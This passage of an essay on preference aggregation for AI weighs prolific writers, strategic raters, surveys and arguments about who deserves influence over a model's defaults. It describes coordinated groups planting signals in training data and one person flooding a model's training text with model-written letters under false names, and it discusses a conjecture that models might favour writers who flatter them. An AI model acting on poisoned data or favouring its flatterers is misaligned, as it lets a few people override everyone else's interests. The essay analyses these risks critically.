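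Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues set out a fuller version of the idea in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). As in the sum for the block of flats, the learner estimates a separate reward function for each person and adds them up with explicit weights. The developer can also limit how much any person or group may lose. They find that ordinary pooled training can amount to a lottery in which the model acts on the wishes of one randomly drawn person. This happens when every rater is perfectly consistent and each rater's share of the labels is the same on every question. A person's chance of being drawn then equals their share of the labels. With 200 documents each, the town's ten writers would together have a 67 per cent chance that the person drawn was one of them.

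Modelling people separately also limits how much influence a person can gain by writing. If the model starts with even odds for each resident and each signal has a β of 1, one trace raises the probability that its author prefers the option it favours to 73 per cent, as before, so the author's expected vote is 0.46. Two hundred essays raise that probability to practically 100 per cent and the writer's expected vote to 1. She then counts for a little over twice as much as a resident who left one trace, compared with 200 times as much in the pool. More essays can't increase her vote further, because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. There are now 396 × 0.46 = 183 votes for B against the writers' net 6 votes for A.

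Starting from even odds matters more than it seems to. A model that knows little about a person needs a starting guess about people in general, and may well take it from the pooled text. If it starts from the pool's 63.4 per cent, a trace for A puts the probability that the resident favours A at 83 per cent, and a trace for B puts it at 39 per cent. Adding up all 1,000 residents now gives A 52.3 per cent. The model has treated residents separately and equally, but the prolific writers still have extra influence because their essays shaped its starting guess about everyone else.

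It is hard to keep prolific writers from outweighing others when most people write very little. *CoPL* (2025), a paper on learning individual preferences from few ratings, tests its method with 8 or 16 ratings per user, far more than the one trace that each of the town's 990 residents provides. With so little data, the model's estimate of a resident comes almost entirely from its starting guess. That guess should therefore be based on a count of people, such as a survey, even if the finer detail comes from whoever writes most.

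### Exaggeration

Limiting how much people write doesn't stop them from exaggerating. Suppose five residents disagree about how chatty the assistant should be, and their true preferences on a scale from 0 to 10 are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean is 4. If the resident who prefers 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 4.8, which is closer to what she wants. If the scale had no upper limit, she could report 16 and raise the mean to exactly 6.

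The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, stays at 4 whether she reports 6, 10 or 16. Reporting below 4 can only move the median further from her own position. The others can't gain by misreporting either, as long as each person prefers outcomes closer to their own position. A rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting is called strategyproof.

Raters can sometimes get a result they prefer under Borda count by misreporting their rankings, so they can also do this when a model is trained on pooled comparisons. Suppose five raters rank three replies, X, Y and Z, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. Three rank them X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, X, Z, so X wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer Y rank X last instead, X drops to 6 points and Y wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand the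 aggregation rule. A contractor paid by the hour may never think about that rule, but people who write for AI have usually thought about how models learn.

Newer methods that allow for different preferences have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two possible replies. One person cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. The first reply scores ½ on both, while the second scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. If both people are honest, the first reply has the higher total, 1 against ¾. But the person who likes detail can get the reply she prefers by claiming to dislike warmth as strongly as the other person likes it. Her false report cancels out the other person's real one, so the second reply wins and the person who likes warmth gets nothing. In the worst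 case, a single rater who does this can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad.

Full protection can make the resulting policy much worse, however. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the total benefit of the best policy, no matter how much data it has. Their proof rests on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either always obey the same person or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule serves some populations terribly.

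To get around this, they assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their method estimates every rater's reward function separately, takes the median on each feature, and plans cautiously for errors in the estimates. Raters then have less to gain by lying as each answers more questions, and the result approaches the best policy as both raters and answers increase. The method needs a lot of data from every rater. Its bound on the loss includes a term that grows with the number of raters and falls only with the square root of the answers per rater. For 1,000 raters, the bound guarantees little until each has made well over a million comparisons. Real performance could be much better than the bound, but a method like this clearly can't work with one trace per resident.

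Wojtowicz and colleagues achieve strategyproofness more easily by asking people for less information. On each question the model may face, a person says only which of two actions she prefers, and the model follows a vote. Because she has only two options and can't say how strongly she feels, she has nothing to exaggerate. They also show that in any strategyproof method, other people's reports determine the menu of outcomes a person can bring about, and the method gives her the one she likes best. Her own report can't add outcomes to that menu. Pooling breaks this condition, since every further essay lets the writer bring about new outcomes.

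The 20 students who needed the grant lose under a median or a simple vote, because they are a minority and neither rule accounts for how much they need it. An average would have helped them, but also anyone who pretended to have the same need. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving extreme preferences their full weight helps in the grant case but could be dangerous in others. When a few people have a great deal at stake, a developer might do better to check their circumstances than to rely on how strongly they write.

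### Writers who coordinate

So far each writer has acted alone. Moritz Hardt and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a group can achieve by changing its data together, which they call algorithmic collective action. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate their set-up. A fraction α of the people who supply training data agree to plant a signal, such as an unusual character, and to pair it with a label of their choice. They succeed if the trained model gives that label to new inputs that carry the signal. For a model that fits its training data perfectly and a group that controls the labels too, the success rate is at least

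1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × (how common the signal already is) × (how strongly existing data favour another label)

where the last factor is at most 1. Take a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data, and set that factor to 1. If one ordinary text in 10,000 already contains the signal, the group succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time. At one in 1,000 the guarantee is 90 per cent, and at one in 100 it is only 1 per cent. The guarantee is therefore strong for rare phrases, which fits the earlier experiment with 250 malicious documents, and nearly worthless for questions that everybody discusses.

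The theory treats each piece of data as belonging to a different person, so α is a share of the data rather than of the people. A few prolific writers can therefore have the same α as a much larger group. If the eight residents who favour A write 200 documents each, they make up 0.8 per cent of the town but produce 54 per cent of its text.

A group's influence depends on how accurately its members follow instructions, as well as on its size. Karan and colleagues trained a small language model on 20,000 résumés to predict suitable careers. The group's members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words and label the résumé "software developer", but some used the wrong character or the wrong label. When the group made up 0.5 per cent of the data, enough mistakes of both kinds cut its success from nearly 100 per cent to below 60 per cent. A group of 0.25 per cent in which one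 member in ten made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5 per cent in which four in ten did.

That is about 45 correct and 5 faulty résumés, against 60 correct and 40 faulty. The larger group had more correct résumés and still did worse, so the faulty ones must have done active harm. Mistakes in the text alone mattered much less, and a group of 1 per cent withstood errors better. These results come from one small classifier, and a language model learning from essays may respond differently. Still, a campaign that recruits thousands of people who only partly follow its instructions could well have less influence than fifty people who follow them exactly.

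Rival groups also interfere with one another. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for this competition to the guarantee. For a model that fits its data perfectly, the penalty is how often other groups use the same signal, multiplied by the ratio of the size of the groups with a different aim to the size of one's own group. If opponents are twice as numerous and use the signal in a tenth of their texts, the guarantee falls by 20 percentage points. Groups that share an aim don't add to each other's penalty. The follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), gives bounds that a group can calculate while knowing little about the others, and tests them on classifiers trained on altered US census data.

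Both papers start from groups that are a random sample of the population before their members change anything, although the later paper also covers groups that differ somewhat from the population. People who write for AI are unlikely to be a random sample. They also have to overcome free-riding, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes as a classic obstacle to collective action. If a campaign shifts the assistant towards volunteering advice, all 305 supporters benefit, including the 297 who never wrote an essay. The few who do write are therefore likely to be those who care most or find writing easiest.

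Differentially private training gives developers some protection by limiting how much any one record can change the model. Battiloro and colleagues cite a finding that it can hinder collectives. However, the limit has to apply to each person's records combined, because otherwise a writer with 200 documents has a separate limit for each one.

### One person, many names

Any remedy that counts people depends on identifying them. In the town, 305 people favour A and 695 favour B. If each resident has contributed one text and the learner pools them, a single supporter of A can create a majority by adding 391 texts. Under a limit of one text per person, she also needs 391 false names to post them under. Computer scientists call this use of false names a Sybil attack. The limit protects against it only to the extent that names are hard to get, so it offers no protection if anyone can open accounts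 freely.

The median fails in the same way. The resident who wanted a chattiness of 6 gained nothing by reporting 10. But if she reports her true preference under five names, as if five people held it, the positions become 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the median is 6.

Until recently, one person would have needed weeks to write 391 letters that sound like different people, which gave some protection against one person outweighing others. A language model can now produce them in minutes, with different ages, occupations and spelling mistakes. Such letters get past duplicate filters, and probably past most attempts to identify authors by style. Organised campaigns also no longer need the identical template letters that used to expose them.

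A filter that merges submissions from the same writer can also harm honest people by mistakenly counting several of them as one. Two neighbours who ask the same chatbot to tidy up their letters may end up with similar prose, and a family may share one account.

Checking the quality of contributions does not solve the problem either. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to filter and weight ratings from ordinary anonymous users, for whom a developer can't rely on contracts, performance tests or questions with known answers. Such a method can remove careless people and vandals, but 391 thoughtful, consistent letters from one person would look like excellent data.

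If a developer accepted statements only from people who show a passport, each person would count once, but many people would not hand over identity documents along with an account of what they most want in life. The rule would also exclude pseudonymous writers such as Gwern. His long record under one name shows that he is a consistent author, but not that he has no other names.

How well a per-person rule works depends on where the text comes from. A developer knows the raters it pays, and a company with paying subscribers knows roughly who they are. Public web text usually comes with no reliable record of how many people wrote it. A capable model might detect that hundreds of essays carry the same ten names and adjust for that, but it can't detect carefully invented names.

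The council would do better to draw 200 residents at random from its register and ask each whether the assistant should volunteer advice. The result would normally fall within about six percentage points of the true 30.5 per cent, close enough to rule out a majority for A. The ten writers would have the same chance of selection as anyone else, and the 391 invented residents could not be selected. The ten writers' essays could still help the council understand why some people want advice and what kind they would welcome.

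## Who writes and who is missing

Averaging each person's documents kept the town's ten prolific writers from outweighing everyone else, but only because the other 990 residents had each left a text. If those residents had left nothing, each of the ten writers would still count once. Eight of the ten want the assistant to volunteer advice, so the learner would estimate that 80 per cent of the town wants it, when the true figure is 30.5 per cent. Statisticians call this selection bias, error that arises when the people who supply data differ from those who do not. Weighting writers equally doesn't correct it, because everyone who didn't write still has a weight of zero.

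### Who puts text online

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet. About 2 billion do not. 王 (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives the agency's figures for different groups:

| Group | Online | Compared with | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
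| High-income countries | 93% | Low-income countries | 32% |
| Towns and cities | 82% | Rural areas | 63% |
| Ages 15 to 24 | 86% | All other ages | 74% |
| Men | 79% | Women | 74% |

Many people who are online publish nothing. In a survey by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, 49 per cent of adults said they posted, commented or shared things on social media in 2025, down from 61 per cent a year earlier, according to GMX's *Fewer adults in the UK posted on social media last year*. The 49 per cent includes people who only share other people's posts, so the proportion who write anything a model could learn from is smaller. MediaCat's *More Brits are wary of social media* notes that many had also switched to posts that disappear after a short time. A crawler will probably never copy those.

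People who write for AI on purpose are a much smaller group still. Gwern, Cowen, Kelly and Alexander all had an English-speaking readership before they took up the subject. If most of a model's information about people's considered values came from writers like these, it would mainly reflect what essayists want.

### Whose opinions models resemble

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues asked language models questions from American opinion polls and found that the answers over-represented some groups. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Durmus and colleagues found similar problems in 2023 with opinions outside the West. Researchers have since tested much newer models on many more people.

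Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, and took its most common answer. Each person then got a score for how closely she matched the model on each question:

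1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of possible answers)

On a question with five possible answers, a person whose answer is one step away from the model's scores 0.8. Average scores across all the questions and people ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model.

The models came closest to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and to people in Scandinavia and central Europe. These gaps are real but fairly small. Sweden had the highest average of any country, 0.09 above Bulgaria, the lowest. That difference is a little under half a step on a five-answer question. People who felt comfortable on their household's income averaged 0.04 higher than those struggling most. Muslims had the lowest average of any social group, 0.05 below Protestants.

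Whose values a model matches probably depends on more than who wrote its training text. People who spent the most time online matched the models better than average, but so did those who spent the least, and people living on farms or in the countryside matched them better than people in big cities. Post-training probably accounts for some of the pattern. Wightman and colleagues suggest that religious people matched the models less closely partly because some questions were about gender equality and same-sex couples, where most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. Developers may well have trained them to do that.

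A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands people, either. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

Differences between countries are larger in worldwide comparisons. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-5, to estimate how people would divide on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Its answers were not especially close to those of people in China, although a Chinese company made the model. Liu and colleagues think the large amount of English and Spanish text online may explain this,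 but they were surprised by how well the model matched Mongolia and Slovakia, which the amount of text can't explain.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) instead sorts people in the same survey into five types by their values. It finds that current models are closest to the smallest type, the 10.5 per cent of respondents who care unusually strongly about power and self-direction.

The same tilt seems to affect the advice models give. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries, about matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people in the user's country, and for Nigeria the gap was 1.85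 points. Japan was the only exception, as the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than surveys show they are. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the study had to compare unlike things, such as advice about an arranged marriage and survey answers about divorce.

### Weighting a lopsided group of writers

Pollsters have long had to deal with groups that answer surveys at different rates. Their standard correction gives each person a weight of

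group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Suppose nine writers are under 40 and one is older, in a population split evenly between the two age groups. The weights are

each younger writer: 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56

the older writer: 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5

The nine younger writers' weights add up to 5, the same as the older writer's weight, so the two halves of the population count equally. If six of the nine younger writers want the assistant to volunteer advice and the older one does not, weighting lowers the share in favour from 60 per cent to 33 per cent.

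This makes the estimate much less precise, because half of it now depends on one person. If the older writer had wanted advice, the weighted share would have been 83 per cent. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate. If w is each person's weight, it is

(Σw)² ÷ Σw² = 10² ÷ (9 × 0.56² + 5²) = 100 ÷ 27.8 = 3.6

With 900 younger writers and 100 older ones, the effective sample would be 360, or fewer than four for every ten writers. A sample of 360 is enough for a decent estimate if the older writers are typical of older people.

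The older writer has a survey weight of 5 because she stands in for older people who wrote nothing, not because she deserves five votes. In the sum for the block of flats, every resident would still have an aggregation weight of 1. The survey weight would only affect the model's estimate of what the silent residents want.

Choosing which groups to balance can still mean deciding whose wishes count. Wightman and colleagues weighted the respondents in each country to represent that country. They deliberately didn't weight countries by population, because they didn't want the largest ones to determine the results. That makes sense in a study of differences between countries, but a developer who used the same method to choose one default for all of Europe would give each person in a small country far more say than each person in a large one.

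### Groups with no writers

If all ten writers are under 40, the weight for older people is 0.5 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A pollster could merge the two age groups, but that assumes older people want what younger people want. Without that assumption, the writers can provide only a range. For example, if 60 per cent of people online want something and nobody knows what the 24 per cent of people offline want, the worldwide share could be anywhere from 46 per cent, if nobody offline wants it, to 70 per cent, if they all do.

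A language model could guess what the missing people want, as it did for the letter-writer's silent neighbours. It may be able to do this better than its usual answers suggest. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as someone from China, its score for China rose from 0.83 to 0.90. But such guesses tend to be worse for the groups that most need them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that six older models predicted the political preferences of liberals and college graduates more accurately than other people's. According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told which country to represent still fall short of its real position, and their answers vary much less than real people's. A model might therefore get a country's average roughly right but miss most of the disagreement within it.

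### When the choice to write depends on the answer

Weighting by age works only if older people who write want roughly the same things as older people who don't. That assumption fails when the value a learner is trying to measure also affects who writes.

Take the question of whether an assistant should remember everything its users tell it. Suppose that 500 people in a town of 1,000 want this and 500 object because they value their privacy. Eight per cent of the first group publish a letter about it, but only 2 per cent of the second group do, since private people don't much like publishing letters. That makes 40 letters in favour and 10 against, so an evenly divided town appears to be 80 per cent in favour. The general rule is

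odds among writers = odds in the population × (writing rate of those in favour ÷ writing rate of those against)

which here gives 4 to 1 = (1 to 1) × (8 ÷ 2).

If both sides have the same mix of ages, incomes and education, weighting by these traits doesn't change the 80 per cent figure. Ten times as many letters would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer. The learner could correct the error using the rate at which each side writes, but it can't calculate those rates from the letters.

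A company that learned about attitudes to AI only from its keenest users would underestimate how worried the public is. In the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic (2026) paid for, 70 per cent of those who never use AI were worried that it would cause job losses, compared with 54 per cent of those who use it at work every day.

Weighting such a company's data by education could even make the error worse. The heaviest users of AI are more likely than average to have been to college, so a pollster would give graduates less weight. But Americans with more education are also more worried about job losses. If that holds among users, the weighting would lower an estimate of public worry that was already too low.

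Wightman and colleagues used each person's country and 15 characteristics, such as age, income and religion, to predict how closely their answers matched a model's. Even the best predictions explained only 28 to 43 per cent of the variation between people, depending on the model. Some of the rest is surely noise, but people in the same survey categories evidently still differ a lot. Adjusting every country to have the same mix of characteristics also did little to bring the countries' averages closer together. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reduced the spread by about 7 per cent.

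### Asking people instead of waiting for them to write

A developer can avoid much of this by choosing whom to ask. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment of 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. Later projects have included people from more countries.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible replies to each. To compare their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies by applying that document. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. The agreement may be partly artificial, because the model had learned from data on human preferences and could have used those preferences to interpret vague rules. Disagreements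 were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It is less likely to accept changes to the rules it ranks highest. This approach is close to the fourth position on how writers should count, in which people supply information and somebody else decides.

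Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read 1,500 short answers in which people described in their own words how an AI should behave. The answers came from PRISM, the dataset with the "Hello" exchange. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other request reached 25 per cent. The people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of an argument, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. Fifteen per cent expressed a view on whether an AI should seem human, and of those, 57 per cent were in favour and 33 per cent against.

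The answers also depended on who took part. People with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this analysis exploratory, but it suggests what a model might get wrong if highly educated people wrote most of the letters.

The largest project of this kind is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). In December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people did, in 70 languages. The most common wish was to do better work (19 per cent). But when the interviewer asked people who began by talking about productivity why it mattered to them, many said they wanted more time with their families.

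| Project | Who took part | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Everyone outside the US |
| OpenAI's rankings | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | People who don't read English |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's answers from PRISM | 1,500 online workers from 75 countries | People who don't speak English or do paid tasks online |
| Anthropic's interviews | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | People who don't use Claude |
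| Anthropic's Public Record | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Children, and people who are offline |

A large sample does very little to correct this. A random sample of 1,000 people would normally come within about three percentage points of the truth, but a sample of 80,508 volunteers can be wrong by any amount if volunteers differ from other people. About 38,000 of those interviewed lived in North America or Western Europe and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has around 15 per cent of the world's people. African users were more positive about AI than American ones. Anthropic thinks this may be partly because its users tend to be early adopters who like new technology. If users are especially likely to be early adopters where fewer people use Claude, some of the difference between regions could come from who uses Claude in each.

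How people were asked also matters. In the interviews, 22 per cent of people raised concerns about jobs and the economy, while 64 per cent of Americans surveyed for the Public Record said they worried about job losses. The survey named job losses in a list of possible harms, while the interviewer asked an open question, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to who took part.

### What can be said for the writers

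A developer might prefer the writers partly because they may know more. Someone who has thought about AI for years may foresee consequences that a person recruited for a ten-minute survey would miss. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations in PRISM and found two in which the user had chosen the reply with the most factual errors, and another in which an expert on Italian comics had spotted fabrications in the model's replies. On questions of fact, a developer should listen to the expert.

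Knowing a lot about AI doesn't tell anyone what other people want from it. It is also hard to tell whether frequent users' views come from experience or temperament. About 6 per cent of Americans use AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and they worry less than the public about every harm in the Public Record. They may have learned that the dangers are exaggerated, or they may have been less inclined to worry to begin with. Anthropic thinks the second explanation is probably right.

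On some questions, heavy users differ little from everyone else. Among the same heavy users, 74 per cent want the government involved in AI, compared with 71 per cent of all Americans. A developer could put a few questions to a small random sample of the public and check whether the writers' answers match. Where they do, the letters are a reasonable guide to what the public wants.

Silence can also be a choice. Ofcom's respondents described themselves as "more selective" about what they post, and adults who decide not to vote in an election have to accept the result. But voters know when the election is and what it will decide. Hardly anyone who stopped posting on Facebook meant to leave the behaviour of future AI models to people who still post, and most of the 2 billion people offline were never in a position to choose. It would be especially unfair to ignore people who stay silent because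 they value privacy, since their silence comes from the very preference that the model then fails to count. (People who refuse to let a model learn from them at all raise a separate question, about consent.)

The strongest objection to recruited samples seems to be that many of the people in them have no considered view. The answers in PRISM averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. OpenAI admits that its participants judged replies without weighing one principle against another. A careful letter is much better evidence of what a person wants than a hurried 40-word answer.

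For estimating what a whole town wants, however, the hurried answers can still be better. Suppose the council asks a random sample of residents about its assistant, and a quarter of them answer by tossing a coin. The expected result is

0.75 × 30.5 + 0.25 × 50 = 35.4 per cent in favour of advice

which is about five points too high. The ten careful writers gave 80 per cent. Random answers do less damage here because they only pull the result towards an even split. Answers that people make up from the wording of the question are more dangerous, since a leading question can push thousands of them in the same direction.

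The council could reduce that danger by giving a smaller sample more time and information about the trade-offs, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend for future studies. Letters would help the council decide what to ask. None of the 1,500 people in PRISM asked for an AI that was forgiving or helped people find meaning in life, perhaps because neither came to mind when they were writing only two to five sentences. Someone who spent a month on a letter might well raise both, and a random sample could then show how many other people care about them.

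### People who cannot write

Some people are missing from every sample. The European Social Survey starts at age 15 and the Public Record at 16. Researchers can ask a ten-year-old what she wants from an AI tutor, but they can't ask a baby. If a father writes a letter about how an AI should treat his baby, it is evidence of what he wants. The letter is still worth reading, because parents usually know their children's needs well and care about them. But when he wants something mainly for his own convenience, such as a machine that keeps the child quiet, somebody has to consider the child's interests separately.

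People who are not yet born have no wishes to measure, and who will exist depends partly on what happens now, so there is no known population to weight a sample towards. Whether unborn people count at all is a question of standing, the first of Baum's three decisions, and data about living people cannot settle it. If a developer decides that they do count, it has to rely on general assumptions about what people need. It can also keep its defaults reversible, so that today's babies can change them once they are old enough to be asked.

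## Whether writing to a model earns a larger say

Someone who has spent a month on a letter to future models may feel she has earned more than an equal say in what they do, because she made an effort her neighbours didn't and addressed the models directly. Even if her letter is good evidence of what she wants, that doesn't show her wishes should get more weight than her neighbours' when a model combines them. She has to show that making an effort, or addressing the model at all, justifies the extra weight.

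### Effort as a sign of strong feeling

A plain count of people can seem unfair, as when the admissions chatbot left out information about a grant that 20 students badly needed. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when the minority cares far more than the majority. If strength of feeling ought to count, writing might reveal it, because few people spend a month writing about something they hardly care about.

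Dahl saw no easy way to put this into practice. Nobody can observe intensity directly, so a rule has to rely on some outward sign of it, and so favours whoever shows that sign. The United States Senate, for example, protects people in thinly populated states whether or not they feel strongly. Giving extra weight to people who write to a model would likewise favour them regardless of how strongly they feel.

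Quadratic voting, which the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl have analysed, is a more exact attempt to count intensity. Voters buy votes with credits, and the price of v votes is v², so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. If each vote is worth b credits to a voter, she gains most by choosing the v that maximises

b × v − v²

which is v = b ÷ 2. Someone who cares three times as much therefore casts three times as many votes.

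Under the quadratic rule each extra vote costs more than the last, but the two-hundredth essay takes no longer to write than the second. If each essay adds the same influence, anyone who finds the first worth writing has reason to continue until she runs out of time. A developer could imitate the quadratic rule by counting n essays from one person as √n. In the town where ten residents wrote 200 essays each, this would put support for volunteering advice at 36.2 per cent, much closer to the true 30.5 per cent than the 63.4 per cent that pooling gives.

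The square root doesn't help people who find writing hard. If writing is c times as much of a burden for someone, she chooses v = b ÷ 2c. Suppose a retired teacher and a home carer with two jobs feel equally strongly, but an hour of writing is four times the burden for the carer, in lost sleep and wages. The teacher ends up with four times the influence. The carer would have to feel four times as strongly to match her, and a person who can't write couldn't match her at all. Effort is also a poor measure of how strongly people feel if they enjoy writing or do it for a living, since they might have written the essays anyway.

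Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the advantage of people with more spare time. When Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which bills to fund, each member had 100 tokens. But an equal allowance doesn't reward writing, because people get the credits whether or not they write. It also can't show who cares most about an issue, only how much each person cares about it relative to other issues.

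Chatbots have weakened the argument further. Suppose a letter takes 20 hours to write, and cooler nights are worth 50 hours of effort to a resident who can't sleep and 5 hours to one who is mildly uncomfortable. Only the first will write. Once a chatbot can produce the letter in 20 minutes, both have reason to send one, and a letter shows only that the outcome was worth at least 20 minutes to its sender.

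### Strong wishes and urgent needs

The intensity of people's preferences might be the wrong thing to measure, even if we could measure it perfectly. In "Preference and Urgency" (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man who would willingly go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon argues that the man's claim to other people's help with the monument is weaker than a claim to their help in getting enough to eat would be. In his view, the strength of a claim depends on how urgent the interest is, by a standard that people with different tastes could accept, and not on how much the claimant wants it satisfied.

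The man may reply that the monument matters more than food. He can act on that ranking in his own life and go hungry, but when he asks others to give something up, he needs a reason they could recognise too.

Suppose one resident publishes fifty essays asking the council's assistant to use formal English. Another is losing his sight and needs the assistant to read his letters aloud, but he has told nobody. If the council can afford only one of these features, it should choose reading aloud, however sincere the essays are. Under a rule that rewarded effort, it would have to choose formal English.

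Scanlon's standard has a drawback too, because somebody has to decide which interests are urgent. Officials may overlook an unusual need, and letters are most useful for pointing out such needs. If a resident explains that sudden alerts from the assistant trigger her seizures, the council learns of a need it hadn't considered. It should then give that need just as much weight for residents with the same condition who never wrote.

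### What telling someone gives the speaker

Addressing a reader might matter even if effort doesn't. In "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), Richard Moran argues that telling someone something is different from giving them evidence. He uses an example from the philosopher H. P. Grice. If a man finds a photograph of his wife embracing a neighbour, it is evidence no matter who left it or why, but a drawing of the same scene gives him no reason to believe it happened until he sees that someone drew it to tell him so. On Moran's view, a person who tells you something assures you that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth, so you can hold her to it.

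The purchases in someone's records are like the photograph. Her hotel review is a less obvious case, because she did tell somebody something. But she gave her assurance to other guests, so a model that reads the review is more like an eavesdropper. Her letter to future models is the only one of these texts in which she takes responsibility towards them for what she says about herself.

This helps explain what seems wrong with always trusting an overheard remark more than a direct one, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the experiment with coloured circles. The extra trust may be justified when the speaker has something to gain. But a listener who treats everything a person says only as evidence about her does not take her word for anything. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that not being believed could be an insult and even an injury.

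Writing to a model doesn't earn anyone a larger say. If two patients are in equal pain and only one can tell the nurse, that patient has a claim to be believed. But if there is only one dose of morphine, having spoken gives her no better claim to it, and the nurse should look harder for signs of pain in the other patient. Similarly, someone who writes to a model has a claim to an honest reading, but that doesn't reduce what the model owes to people who haven't written.

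It is also unclear whether a language model can be told something in Moran's sense, which requires the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention and accept her assurance. This is especially doubtful in pretraining, where the letter is one more text for the model to predict. A reader who thinks the model has not been told anything can still treat the letter as evidence.

If there is a duty not to misread, a reader shouldn't turn "pro-life" into "compassion" or present its own guesses as the writer's words. OpenAI has adopted something similar for users of its models. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the October 2026 version of its Model Spec tells models to keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred, and not to store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one.

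Writers would have a stronger claim if a developer had invited them to write. English courts require public bodies that consult residents to consider the responses conscientiously. A council that consults on a bypass and receives 900 letters against it must consider them, though it may still build the road. An invitation can therefore entitle people to have their views considered, but not to decide the outcome.

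### Favours for people who write to models

In a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Should you be writing for the AIs?*, Tyler Cowen suggests that models might reward people who write for them, even without a rule requiring it. He compares models to scholars, who are more likely to cite people who cite them. Models learn about human civilisation from their training, including its norms of reciprocal cooperation, so he thinks there is a reasonable chance that they will behave in broadly the same way, and he advises being nice to them. He offers no test of this conjecture. The reward he has in mind is that models will pass on a writer's ideas more often, not that they will give her wishes more weight.

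His own example can be explained without favouritism. He asks whether future AIs will consider Isaac Asimov a more important science fiction writer than Ray Bradbury, who also wrote about AI but less obsessively. If someone asks about robots in fiction, a model has good reason to mention Asimov first, because he wrote more about them. But if it also ranked Asimov's stories about Mars above Bradbury's because Asimov had paid more attention to machines, it would be returning a favour.

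People accept some favouritism when the favour is the giver's own to give, as when a baker saves the last loaf for a customer who has been kind to her. But a judge can't rule for someone because that person praised him, since the ruling isn't his to give away. A model that sets a default for a whole town is much closer to the judge, because any extra influence it gave the writers would come from the other residents.

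Reciprocity would also be unfair to critics. Someone who openly distrusts AI has at least as much at stake in how the town's assistant behaves as an enthusiast does. If models favoured friendly writers, critics would lose influence because of the opinion they expressed.

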